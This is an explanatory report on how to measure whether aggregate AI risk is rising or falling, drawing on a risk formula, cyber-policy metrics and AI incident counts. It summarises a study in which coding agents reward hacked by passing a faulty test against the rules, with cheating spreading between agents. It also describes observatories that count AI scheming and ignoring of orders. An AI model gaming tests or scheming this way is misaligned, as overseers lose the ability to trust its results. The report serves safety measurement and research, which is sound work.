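# Measuring whether AI risk is rising or falling across all deployed systems

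## What it means for AI risk to fall across all deployed systems

Aggregate AI risk is the expected harm from all the AI systems in use over a period, such as a year. It includes harm from both accidents and deliberate misuse, and covers systems such as chatbots, coding agents, driverless cars and models that people run on their own computers. Expected harm counts each possible harm in proportion to its likelihood and severity. A government that wants to know whether AI as a whole is becoming safer is asking whether this quantity is falling.

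There is no agreed way to work out whether AI risk is falling across all deployed systems. Developers, government institutes and academics publish a great deal of safety evidence, but most of it concerns one model at a time, such as how well the model writes malicious code or how often a tester can persuade it to break its rules. Even if each new model does better on such tests than the last, overall risk may not be falling.

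### Why results for single models do not add up

Many of the tests do not measure risk, even for the model being tested. AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger precautions once a model passes some threshold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that these thresholds concern what a model can do, which is only a source of risk. Whether harm follows depends on who wants to cause it, whom they target and how good the target's defences are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, likewise treats a benchmark result as a sign that a capability exists, but a poor guide to how likely or how damaging its use would be.

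Even better tests of individual models would not show how much weight to give each model when estimating overall risk. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents an index that rates 18 models on 19 public benchmarks. A model's score depends heavily on how its results are combined, and scores fall by 14 to 37 points when the index uses the worst case instead of the average. Estimating the risk across all deployed systems from such scores would require knowing how much people use each model, and for what. A dangerous model with a thousand users may add less to the total risk than a fairly safe one with a billion. If use moves towards riskier models or tasks (a mix shift), the overall rate of harm can rise even while every model improves.

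Some developers assess a model's marginal risk, meaning how much danger its release adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Comparing each model with its rivals in this way can miss a cumulative rise in risk. If a rule permits any model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, ten successive releases could all comply and the last would be 63% more dangerous than the original model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this slippery slope.

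Anthropic acknowledges that the level of catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026), and Google DeepMind makes a similar admission about its own framework. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that safety is a property of a whole system, including its people, and never of one component. By that standard, a company framework mostly enforces boundaries that the developer set for itself. Enforcing them can lower real-world risk, according to the paper, but it is not evidence that the risk across the deployed system is acceptable.

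### Aggregate risk as a sum

Safety engineers usually define risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take that definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. Murray and colleagues turn it into a product of three terms: how often something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm. With use counted explicitly, and safeguards kept apart from what happens after they fail, the same idea extends to every system at once:

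R = Σ (N × a × m × h × s)

The sign Σ is an instruction to work out the product for each system and add up the results. For any one system:

- N is the amount of use, or exposure, in tasks, conversations, miles or another unit.
- a is the chance that a use is an attack or a failure: a person tries to do harm with the system, or the system goes wrong by itself.
- m is the chance that safeguards miss it. Safeguards include the model's own refusals, filters and human review.
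- h is the chance that harm follows once the safeguards have missed. A fraudulent email may land in a spam folder, and a nurse may notice a wrong dose.
- s is severity, the average size of the harm when there is one.

Each chance is conditional on the steps before it, so the chances can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. A system that can do several kinds of harm requires a separate calculation for each kind, since fraud and medical error will differ in every factor except perhaps N.

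The closest published formula, by Anterola and colleagues, covers cyber and biological misuse. It multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then sums the results over all attack routes. It also includes a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. This multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, is lower for restricted access, and can exceed 1 for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The five-factor version has no separate factor for release because release affects risk through N, a and m.

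Using the formula requires choosing a unit for severity. Fraud can be measured in dollars and medical error in deaths, but adding the two requires deciding how many dollars equal one death, which people will dispute. Keeping separate totals avoids the dispute, but one total may rise while another falls.

A criminal who writes a fraudulent email with a chatbot might have written it anyway. The sum above counts all the harm from that email, whereas Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. Subtracting it gives a better measure of what AI has changed, but requires a baseline of harm without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that baseline to become harder to observe as attackers work AI into their operations in ways outsiders cannot see.

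Separating the factors is useful because some can rise while others fall. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI helps attackers: it lets them launch more attacks, makes each attack more likely to succeed, and lets them go after larger and better-defended victims. Stronger safeguards could lower the success rate of attacks even as attackers launch more of them and pursue larger targets.

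### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, people give AI systems 100 million tasks in a year. One task in 1,000 is an attack or a failure, for a total of 100,000. Safeguards miss one in ten of those, or 10,000, and one in ten of the misses leads to harm. That is 1,000 harms, or 10 per million tasks.

The next year, developers improve their safeguards, which now miss one in twenty. The rate of harm halves to 5 per million tasks, and developers can truthfully report that their systems are twice as safe. But use has grown fourfold, to 400 million tasks, so the total number of harms has doubled to 2,000. To hold the total at 1,000, developers would have had to cut the rate by three quarters.

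The share of chatbot conversations about self-harm that go badly may have fallen even as their number rose. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the share that went badly fell from 60% to a third, while the number rose by two thirds.

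These rough figures rest on rates that OpenAI published for ChatGPT and on the assumption that other chatbots behave similarly. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainties in their estimate, the probability that use rose and harm per use fell was only 59%, and most of the remaining probability went to "unclassifiable". The estimate also covers only bad replies (N, a and m in the formula), not how many people were physically harmed.

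### Three things "falling" can mean

In the invented example, the rate of harm halved but total harm doubled, so whether risk fell depends on what "risk" means. It can mean total harm, harm per use, or the chance of a catastrophe. *Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025) makes the same division for losses from cyberattacks.

Society bears the total harm. If the number of cases doubles, hospitals, courts and fraud victims have more to deal with, even if the rate of harm has fallen. R tracks this total.

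Harm per use is R divided by the amount of use. It matters to a person deciding whether to give a task to an AI system, and it is the fairer test of whether developers are getting better at their work. It also allows for the benefits of use. If people gain from each of those 400 million tasks, the gains may justify a doubling of harm.

The chance of a catastrophe is the probability that at least one event in the period exceeds a very high threshold of harm. Two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set that threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. R in principle already includes events of this size, but AI losses may have a fat tail, in which a few extreme events outweigh all the others. If so, several years without an extreme event are only weak evidence that R is low.

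The chance of a catastrophe can change even when R does not. Suppose that 1,000 applications each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year, for an average of one failure a year. If the applications run on unrelated models, most years have two failures or fewer. If they all run on the same model and share its faults, 999 years in 1,000 have no failures and the remaining year has 1,000 at once. The average is the same, but sharing a model is far more dangerous in the sense that SB 53 addresses.

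Real deployment has moved some way towards the shared model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and even models that different companies developed separately may share vulnerabilities. If all users moved to one very reliable model, total harm and harm per use could both fall while the chance of a catastrophe rose.

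### Outcome and attribute indicators

Nobody can observe all five factors for every system, so people tracking aggregate risk must rely on indicators. Outcome indicators measure harm that has happened, such as money lost or people injured. Attribute indicators measure properties of the system that produces the harm, such as the share of attacks that get past its safeguards. Each common indicator reflects a different part of the formula and can change even when aggregate risk does not.

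| Indicator | Part of the formula | Kind | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost, people injured | The whole product, after the event | Outcome | Changes in who reports losses |
| Incident counts | N × a × m × h, with severity left out | Outcome, but incomplete | More press attention |
| Takedowns (accounts or operations that a provider removes for misuse) | Mainly a, as one provider sees it | Attribute | Better detection |
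| Attack success rate (the share of attempts to make a model break its rules that succeed in a test) | m | Attribute | Harder or easier tests |
| Spread of open-weight models | N on systems whose safeguards a user can remove, and so m | Attribute | Downloads that nobody uses |

Incident counts are hard to classify. Every incident involves some harm, but a plain count gives a small fraud the same weight as a death. Scott lists the frequency of cyber incidents under attributes.

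Outcome indicators are the stronger measure in principle because they track harm, which is what everyone wants to reduce. But they arrive late, and they can't measure the risk of a kind of catastrophe that has never occurred. Attribute indicators are available earlier, but their link to harm is untested. For example, halving the attack success rate lowers R only if attackers do not try twice as often or move to another model. Outcomes are best used to check a risk model's predictions. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when yearly harm figures show no effect. Researchers can then look for the assumption that was wrong.

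An estimate that omits some sources of risk can be wrong about whether total risk is rising or falling, as well as about how large it is. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought that many current risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm can occur. A lower bound can fall from one year to the next while the risk it leaves out grows.

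### Harm that arises between systems

Harm that emerges when several AI systems and people interact has no obvious place in a sum over systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for analysis of these risks, which tests of individual systems might miss. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School study, offers a measurement of how much such tests can miss.

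Sumer Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade tricks to pass the tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking.

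Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching cheats helped only somewhat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw a cheat on file also cheated.

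Cheating also spread between agents. Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents. The share of cheats reached 30% within a few rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

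The formula still holds when systems influence one another, because expected harms still add up. The error comes from estimating its factors from tests of models in isolation. A tester who watched lone agents on this task would estimate a 7% chance of cheating. That estimate would be off by a factor of thirteen for a team with an accepted cheat on record, even though the model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both settings.

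The size of the effect outside the laboratory is much less certain. About 16,000 of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and cheating on a faulty test does not yet harm anybody. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but some agents cheated without an example. In teams whose instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, although Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

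Evidence from real deployments is thinner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, but the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Interaction doesn't always make things worse, as the warnings in Vaid's networks show. A total built from tests of single models could therefore be too high or too low, and Vaid proposes testing agents while they can see other agents' graded work.

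## How governments tried to measure national cyber risk

Governments have tried for about two decades to measure whether their countries' computer systems are becoming more or less secure overall. Cyber risk is hard to measure for much the same reasons as aggregate AI risk. Attackers adapt to defences, private companies hold most of the data, and a precaution that protects one organisation may only send the attacker to another. In 2003 the security researcher Dan Geer and two colleagues listed basic questions for a company's head of security, such as whether the company was better off than a year earlier. Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, finds that American policymakers still cannot answer those questions for the country.

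### An audit of the national strategy

In March 2023, the White House published a National Cybersecurity Strategy, and that July it published a plan of 69 initiatives to carry it out. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Congress had created in 2021, coordinated the work. According to R Street's *White House to incorporate performance metrics into national cybersecurity strategy*, an ONCD official had promised that the strategy would measure the performance of federal agencies and of the country as a whole.

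The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *National Cyber Director Needs to Take Additional Actions* (2024) that the initiatives had deliverables, milestones and completion dates, but no measures of whether they improved security. ONCD staff answered that their overall measure would be the percentage of initiatives finished on time. Of the 11 initiatives due by the end of the 2023 fiscal year, 10 were complete. The staff agreed that outcome measures would be valuable but said that "such measures do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general".

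GAO thought this too pessimistic and suggested some possible measures. ONCD could count the security alerts that agencies produce from incident reports, and ask recipients whether the alerts helped. It could count the government's operations against criminal groups and time how quickly agencies organised them. It could also use the Treasury's data on ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The Treasury had put the value of ransomware incidents in 2021 at about $886 million.

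The auditor had asked for outcome measures, but *Counting the Costs in Cybersecurity* (Scott, 2024) objects that most of the measures it suggested don't track outcomes either. The number of alerts or operations shows how busy the government is. Only the Treasury figure comes close to measuring harm, and it covers one kind of crime.

### Loss estimates that differ a thousandfold

Estimates of the money lost to cyber incidents in 2022 differ by a factor of nearly 1,700. Scott found figures of about $5 billion from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and $10.3 billion from the FBI, for the United States alone. Comparitech, a consumer technology website, put losses at $42.8 billion. Much higher estimates came from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures ($6.9 trillion), the data company Statista ($7.08 trillion), and Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House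 ($8.4 trillion).

Part of the gap arises because the sources disagree on what a cyber incident is and which of its costs to include. The FBI's total for one country is twice the IMF's for the world, so the two cannot be measuring the same thing. The FBI takes complaints from individuals, including victims of online scams.

Differences in method explain more of the gap between estimates. The IMF and the FBI seem to rely entirely on confirmed incidents, so their figures leave out losses that victims never reported. The larger figures go well beyond confirmed incidents, and few of their publishers fully explain how. Cybersecurity Ventures published its figure for 2022 in November 2020, so it was a forecast. Scott found no publisher that had revised such a forecast to allow for new policies or technologies, and no study that compared forecast losses with reported ones.

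Many of the reports come from companies, some of which sell protection against the losses they estimate. This gives those companies a reason to prefer methods that produce large estimates, though the estimates aren't necessarily wrong. A company can also stop publishing a series or withdraw old reports, which leaves policymakers without the data to track a trend.

Careful researchers' estimates can be misused too. Scott quotes a 2019 paper in which Ross Anderson and colleagues describe what happened to their own earlier estimates. They had scaled British figures up to the whole world, listed them in a table, and warned readers not to add them up, but journalists did. The headline total for global cybercrime was essentially twenty times the researchers' estimate of British income tax evasion, the largest item in the table.

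The problem affects other statistics too. According to Help Net Security's *Six metrics policymakers need to track cyber resilience*, insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, but that percentage depends on which estimate of total losses is used.

### How the substitutes failed

Without a reliable measure of harm, governments and companies have used figures that are easier to collect. These have failed in several ways.

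The number of organisations that follow official advice is easy to count, but a rise doesn't necessarily mean they are safer, because the advice may be wrong. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidance many American companies follow, used to recommend passwords that mixed letters, numbers and symbols, with frequent changes. The mix was meant to defeat attackers who guess from lists of common passwords, and the changes were meant to force them to keep starting again. As Scott recounts, people instead rotated between similar passwords and added predictable endings such as "123!", and attackers compiled new lists to match. Anyone who tracked compliance would have recorded an improvement while accounts were becoming easier to break into.

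Advice that works for each person who follows it may still do little for a country. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, almost certainly makes an account safer. But if enough accounts remain without it, attackers can target those instead. Scott suggests adoption might have to pass some threshold before total harm falls, and nobody knows where that threshold is. ONCD's percentage of initiatives finished on time is an even less direct measure of harm, since an initiative can finish on time without changing anyone's behaviour.

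The number of software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) found in a year may rise because programmers became more careless or because researchers searched harder. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, Columbia University, 2025) gives the example of zero-days, which are flaws that defenders learn about only after attackers have used them. Google observed 97 in 2023, over 50% more than the year before, but this count alone does not show whether defenders were doing better or worse.

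Breaking a count into types doesn't solve this. One class of memory error fell from about half of the memory flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2015 to only 15% in 2022, after Microsoft worked to reduce it. But nearly every other class became more common over the same years, and Scott points out that the data do not show which ones attackers used or how much damage they did.

Counts of attacks are worse. The Pentagon reported stopping 36 million malicious emails a day in 2018, and Microsoft has cited 300 million attacks a day on its customers. Scott suspects many of Microsoft's 300 million are automated scans and routine scam emails. The share of attacks that defenders stop would be far more informative, but Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, rejects it as useless in practice because nobody can know the total number of attacks.

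Counts of cyber incidents miss attacks that nobody has noticed. A hacker can steal a file by copying it, so victims may have no missing data to alert them. In March 2020, attackers began inserting malicious code into updates of Orion, a program from the company SolarWinds that organisations use to manage their networks. Defenders did not discover the spying campaign until December, so any count of incidents made that summer would have left out one of the most serious of the decade.

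Successful defence can be just as hard to see. Josephine Wolff's *How do we know when cyber defenses are working?*, published by Brookings, discusses the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when cyberattacks did less damage than many experts had predicted. Microsoft counted 22 successful destructive attacks in the first week of the war and fewer than ten in each of the following weeks, even though attempts seemed to be increasing. Outsiders could not tell whether Ukraine's defences were very good, or whether Russia had made a half-hearted effort or kept its best tools in reserve.

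Wolff suggests publishing more about near misses. In April 2022 Ukraine announced that it had stopped an attack on its power grid that could have cut off power to two million people. To judge the defences from that case, outsiders would need to know how far the attackers got. Useful details would include how many machines they reached, which controls they evaded and what they could have destroyed before somebody caught them. Defenders have good reasons to keep such details secret, at least for a while.

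The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, but most of these reports leave out the cost, which limits their use as data on harm. In 2025, Scott found that only seven of the nearly 200 available reports included a cost estimate.

Companies report some costs of cyber incidents where researchers would not look for them. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded flights. Delta Air Lines told the SEC that it had lost at least $500 million, but filed the report under a general heading instead of the ones normally used for cyber incidents. Parametrix, an insurance firm, had estimated the losses of all the airlines it studied at $860 million, so either Delta lost far more than its competitors or the estimate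 was too low.

The 2023 strategy called for more operations to disrupt criminals, and the government stepped up sanctions, prosecutions and attacks on their servers. During this crackdown, in October 2024, Microsoft reported that ransomware attacks on its customers had nearly tripled. Scott sees several ways to interpret the increase. Attacks might have quadrupled without the crackdown. The criminals might have bought new servers and moved to easier victims, which would be displacement. Or the operations might have prevented some attacks, but too few to justify the expense.

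Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that ransomware groups' income fell 35% in 2024, partly because more victims refused to pay. Healey and Jain compared this with data from another company, Cyentia, which found that the loss from each ransomware incident was growing. Ransoms are only part of the harm, since a hospital that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of work. The number of attacks, the criminals' income and the victims' losses can move in different directions, so a government could choose whichever measure suited it.

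### The case for measuring harm first

Scott concludes that policymakers should start by measuring harm. Attackers keep changing how attribute indicators relate to harm, so a defence that mattered last year may matter less now. Measuring harm directly doesn't require understanding that relationship, because a million-dollar theft is the same loss whether the thief exploited a software flaw or tricked an accountant.

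Scott repeatedly compares cyber policy to monetary policy. The Federal Reserve's theory of how interest rates affect prices is disputed and imperfect, but the Fed can check the inflation rate afterwards. Cyber policymakers have plenty of interventions but no comparable measure for checking the results.

The harms are financial loss, death and injury, disruption of services, and stolen information. Many of these can be measured in money, and others have their own natural units. R Street's *Taking the Measure of a National Cyber Metrics Program* suggests that the average length of an outage after an attack would be more useful than the number of attacks. Stolen information is hard to measure because the harm depends on what the thief does with it, perhaps years later. No one has a sensible way to put a dollar value on a foreign government reading diplomats' email.

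The proposal is realistic because much of the reporting already happens. Defence contractors, hospitals, banks, telephone companies and federal agencies all have to report certain incidents, and every state has its own law on data breaches. Scott wants these rules to require at least one later update with a revised cost estimate and an explanation of the method. All the reports would go to a single office, which would combine them much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines prices from across the economy.

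Companies also might not report honestly. R Street describes outright mistrust of national statistics among private firms, which worry about legal liability and about who will see their data. A rule that requires a cost estimate gives a company a reason to understate the cost, or to decide that the incident did not have to be reported.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Healey and Jain prefer to use existing data. Their framework groups the signs that defenders are gaining an advantage over attackers under threat, vulnerability and consequence. If defenders were gaining, attackers would have to use harder methods and would get caught sooner, software would contain fewer serious flaws, and incidents would become rarer and less expensive. No single data series is reliable, but a trend is more believable when several independent sources show it.

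Most of the figures governments used come from companies. Mandiant and Verizon investigate breaches, Veracode scans software for flaws, Cobalt tests systems by attacking them, and Cyentia analyses data on losses.

| Group | Indicator | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Time that intruders remain in a network (Mandiant) | From over 400 days in 2011 to about 12 |
| Threat | Breaches that depend on tricking a person (Verizon) | Down by about a quarter |
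| Vulnerability | Applications free of a standard list of major flaws (Veracode) | From 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025 |
| Vulnerability | Median time to fix a serious flaw (Cobalt) | From 112 days in 2017 to 37 |
| Consequence | Incidents that companies report each quarter (Cyentia) | 6.5 times the 2008 level |
| Consequence | Median loss per incident, after inflation (Cyentia) | 15 times the 2008 level |
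| Consequence | Median loss as a share of the firm's revenue (Cyentia) | Nearly 8 times the 2008 level |

The improvements in threat and vulnerability are large, and more than one source supports some of them. Verizon also found that intruders spend less time in networks, even after accounting for ransomware attackers, who eventually want the victim to notice them. Google halved the number of memory flaws in its Android operating system.

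Almost none of this shows up in the consequences. Insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents were the only indicator that had clearly fallen. The FBI's figure for total losses rose sharply even as the number of complaints fell. No country or American state had declared an emergency over a cyber incident before 2015, but a growing number have since. Healey and Jain found no solid data on deaths.

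One explanation they offer is that pressure on attackers removes the weakest and leaves "fewer but fiercer predators". Another possibility is that harm grew because the internet grew, as the political scientist Eric Jardine had argued in 2015. The averages also combine opposite trends. Since 2008 the chance of an incident has fallen by a third for the largest companies and doubled for small ones, so firms that can afford good security may have become safer while the rest became less safe.

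The consequence figures count only incidents that came to light, and breach laws have brought more to light. The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Cyentia found that a typical firm was 3.7 times as likely to have an incident as in 2008, a bigger rise than the doubling among small firms. Either medium-sized firms fared much worse than both small and large ones, or the mix of firms in the data changed.

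### Testing the two approaches against each other

The case for relying on imperfect data is that policymakers mostly need to know the direction of a trend. *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* (Healey, 2024) compares them to a central banker who sees inflation rise from 6% to somewhere between 7.6% and 7.8%. The banker would make the same decision anywhere in that range.

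Incomplete data on cyber losses can still show a trend if the errors stay about the same from year to year. A source that always captures 5% of losses understates the total but still shows whether losses are rising or falling. If a new law raises that share to 10%, recorded losses double even though actual losses haven't changed. Combining several sources doesn't fix this if the same law affects them all. Inflation statistics track trends more reliably because statisticians work hard to keep their methods consistent, whereas security companies report on whichever customers they have at the time.

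An accurate trend can also be ambiguous. Google found that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers fell from 63 days in 2018 to five days in 2023. Healey and Jain count this as good news, perhaps a sign that quick repairs are forcing attackers to hurry. But it also leaves companies five days to install a repair instead of two months. If the interval had grown, one could have called that good news too. Healey and Jain likewise read the increase in zero-days as a sign that attackers can no longer rely on old flaws, but one could also have called a decrease good news.

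Healey's partial remedy is to say in advance what success would look like. Since about 2018, the American military has pursued a policy of "defending forward", disrupting hostile hackers before they reach American networks. Its supporters promised a strong effect but did not say whether attacks should drop steeply, level off or merely grow more slowly, so almost any result is compatible with their claims. Publishing a forecast of the trend in attacks beforehand would give critics something to check, though it would not prove that the policy caused any change.

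The 2025 figures are good evidence for Scott's position. Intruders were leaving sooner, programmers were making fewer mistakes, and companies were fixing them faster, but recorded losses had still gone up. An official who had seen only the threat and vulnerability data would have concluded that the country was becoming safer. Healey and Jain do not dispute Scott's priority, and write that reducing threat and vulnerability will "matter little if consequence doesn't follow".

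But a government that had only harm data would not know how to respond to rising losses. Losses might be rising because defences had failed, because there were more criminals, or because more of the economy had moved online. Each cause calls for a different response, and only data on attackers, defences and use can distinguish them. Harm data also would not reveal a catastrophe before it happened, so Scott also recommends tracking attributes such as how many services depend on the same few suppliers. Governments should use harm data to decide whether things have improved, and the other indicators to explain why and to warn of harm that has not happened yet. The United States has not yet collected harm data good enough for this.

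### Progress since 2025

The best hope for such data is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finishes the detailed rule, organisations in sectors such as energy and health care will have to report serious incidents to the agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA published a draft in April 2024 but missed a legal deadline to finish the rule by October 2025. In June 2026 it was still gathering opinions at public meetings (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*).

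The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, using a new form with more detailed questions about the attackers' methods. CISA had also lost at least a third of its staff by March, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026).

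Even a finished rule may not produce good figures on harm, because a victim seldom knows three days after an attack what it will cost. The draft required companies to update their reports, but Scott found it unclear whether the updates would have to include losses.

Representative Jim Langevin proposed a national Bureau of Cybersecurity Statistics in 2022, and two years later Healey was still urging Congress to create one. Scott's more modest plan was to expand a small statistics office that already existed in the Department of Homeland Security. Zurich Insurance Group wants every country to have such a bureau and has proposed six indicators for them to publish. According to Help Net Security, no country collects all six consistently, and the European Union's reporting rules fully cover only one, the number of significant incidents.

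Healey and Jain planned to extend their framework into a fuller catalogue of indicators and then an annual report. Aspen Digital has since drawn on their work to propose a national dashboard of five figures: the share of exploited flaws more than a year old, the number of significant incidents, the time taken to contain an attack, total economic loss, and unfilled cybersecurity jobs. Only economic loss measures harm directly, and Aspen Digital has yet to choose a method for measuring it. Zurich's list omits economic loss but includes the share of organisations with cyber insurance or a security audit. As an insurer, Zurich has some interest in seeing that share rise.

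According to GAO, ONCD accepted its recommendation on outcome measures and in August 2025 expected to satisfy it with the 2026 version of its implementation plan. The White House then replaced the strategy. The new one was published on 6 March 2026 without the action plan that the National Cyber Director had said would accompany it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). In November the White House fired the director, Sean Cairncross, and chose the Pentagon's chief information officer to replace him, according to unnamed sources in DiMolfetta's *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (2026).

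### The same weaknesses in AI data

Measures of AI risk are open to the same failures:

| Failure in cyber data | Example | AI measure at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Good practice mistaken for safety | Password rules that weakened accounts | Number of developers with a safety framework |
| Counts that rise with detection | Software vulnerabilities | Incident counts and takedowns |
| Harm that nobody notices | Nine months of spying through SolarWinds | Misuse of open-weight models on private computers |
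| Reports without costs | Seven cost estimates in nearly 200 company reports | Incident databases that do not record severity |
| Attacks that increase during a crackdown | Ransomware in 2024 | Takedowns, if banned users move to other models |
| Better defences without less harm | Faster detection of intruders while losses grew | Attack success rate |
| Totals with different scopes | Losses for 2022 of $5 billion or $8.4 trillion | Estimates of losses from AI-assisted fraud |

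## Counting AI incidents

The simplest evidence on whether AI is doing more harm is a count of the times it has gone wrong. The three most useful public counts come from the AI Incident Database, the OECD and the Loss of Control Observatory. Human editors compile the AI Incident Database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to find incidents in the news. The Loss of Control Observatory searches social media for cases of AI systems acting against their users' instructions. They define an incident so differently that their totals can't be compared or added together.

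### How an event gets counted

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database so that AI companies could learn from each other's failures, as airlines do. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) explains that people submit news reports and the editors merge all reports about one event into a single numbered incident. The total includes both events that caused harm and events that nearly did, according to Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026).

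One entry can represent very little harm or a great deal. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists every entry that the database added from May to July 2026. A scam that used a fake picture of a missing puppy and a similar scam about another dog count as two incidents, while a network of investment scams across 15,500 web domains counts as one. A system that reportedly skipped names at an Arizona graduation ceremony adds as much to the total as a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved.

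The OECD has automated the whole process of counting AI incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. Finally, another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already recorded and merges any that match.

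The software stops adding articles to an event after four days. The OECD acknowledges that later coverage of the same story is likely to appear as a separate event, so a long-running scandal may count several times.

The models also classify a broad range of events as harmful. One AI incident in the OECD monitor is a report that Barclays had cut its workforce by 5% after AI made some of its work more efficient. Another is a complaint from Australia's online safety regulator that technology companies were not using AI enough to detect child sexual abuse.

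The OECD's methodology gives no yearly totals, and its daily figures conflict. It mentions around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another, which would be about 3,700 or 11,000 a year. In November 2024, the OECD replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models and began relabelling the earlier entries. Until it finishes, a rise or fall in the count across that date could come from the change of method.

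The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory looks for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the user or developer, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct order. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe its method and first results:

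1. They collected about 3.4 million posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with a term for scheming or a reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of the posts, leaving 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each remaining post out of 9 for evidence of scheming. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
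4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. A minimum score of 6 would have left only 182. The total therefore depends heavily on how strictly the model scores borderline cases, and a future model that scores them slightly differently could change it considerably.

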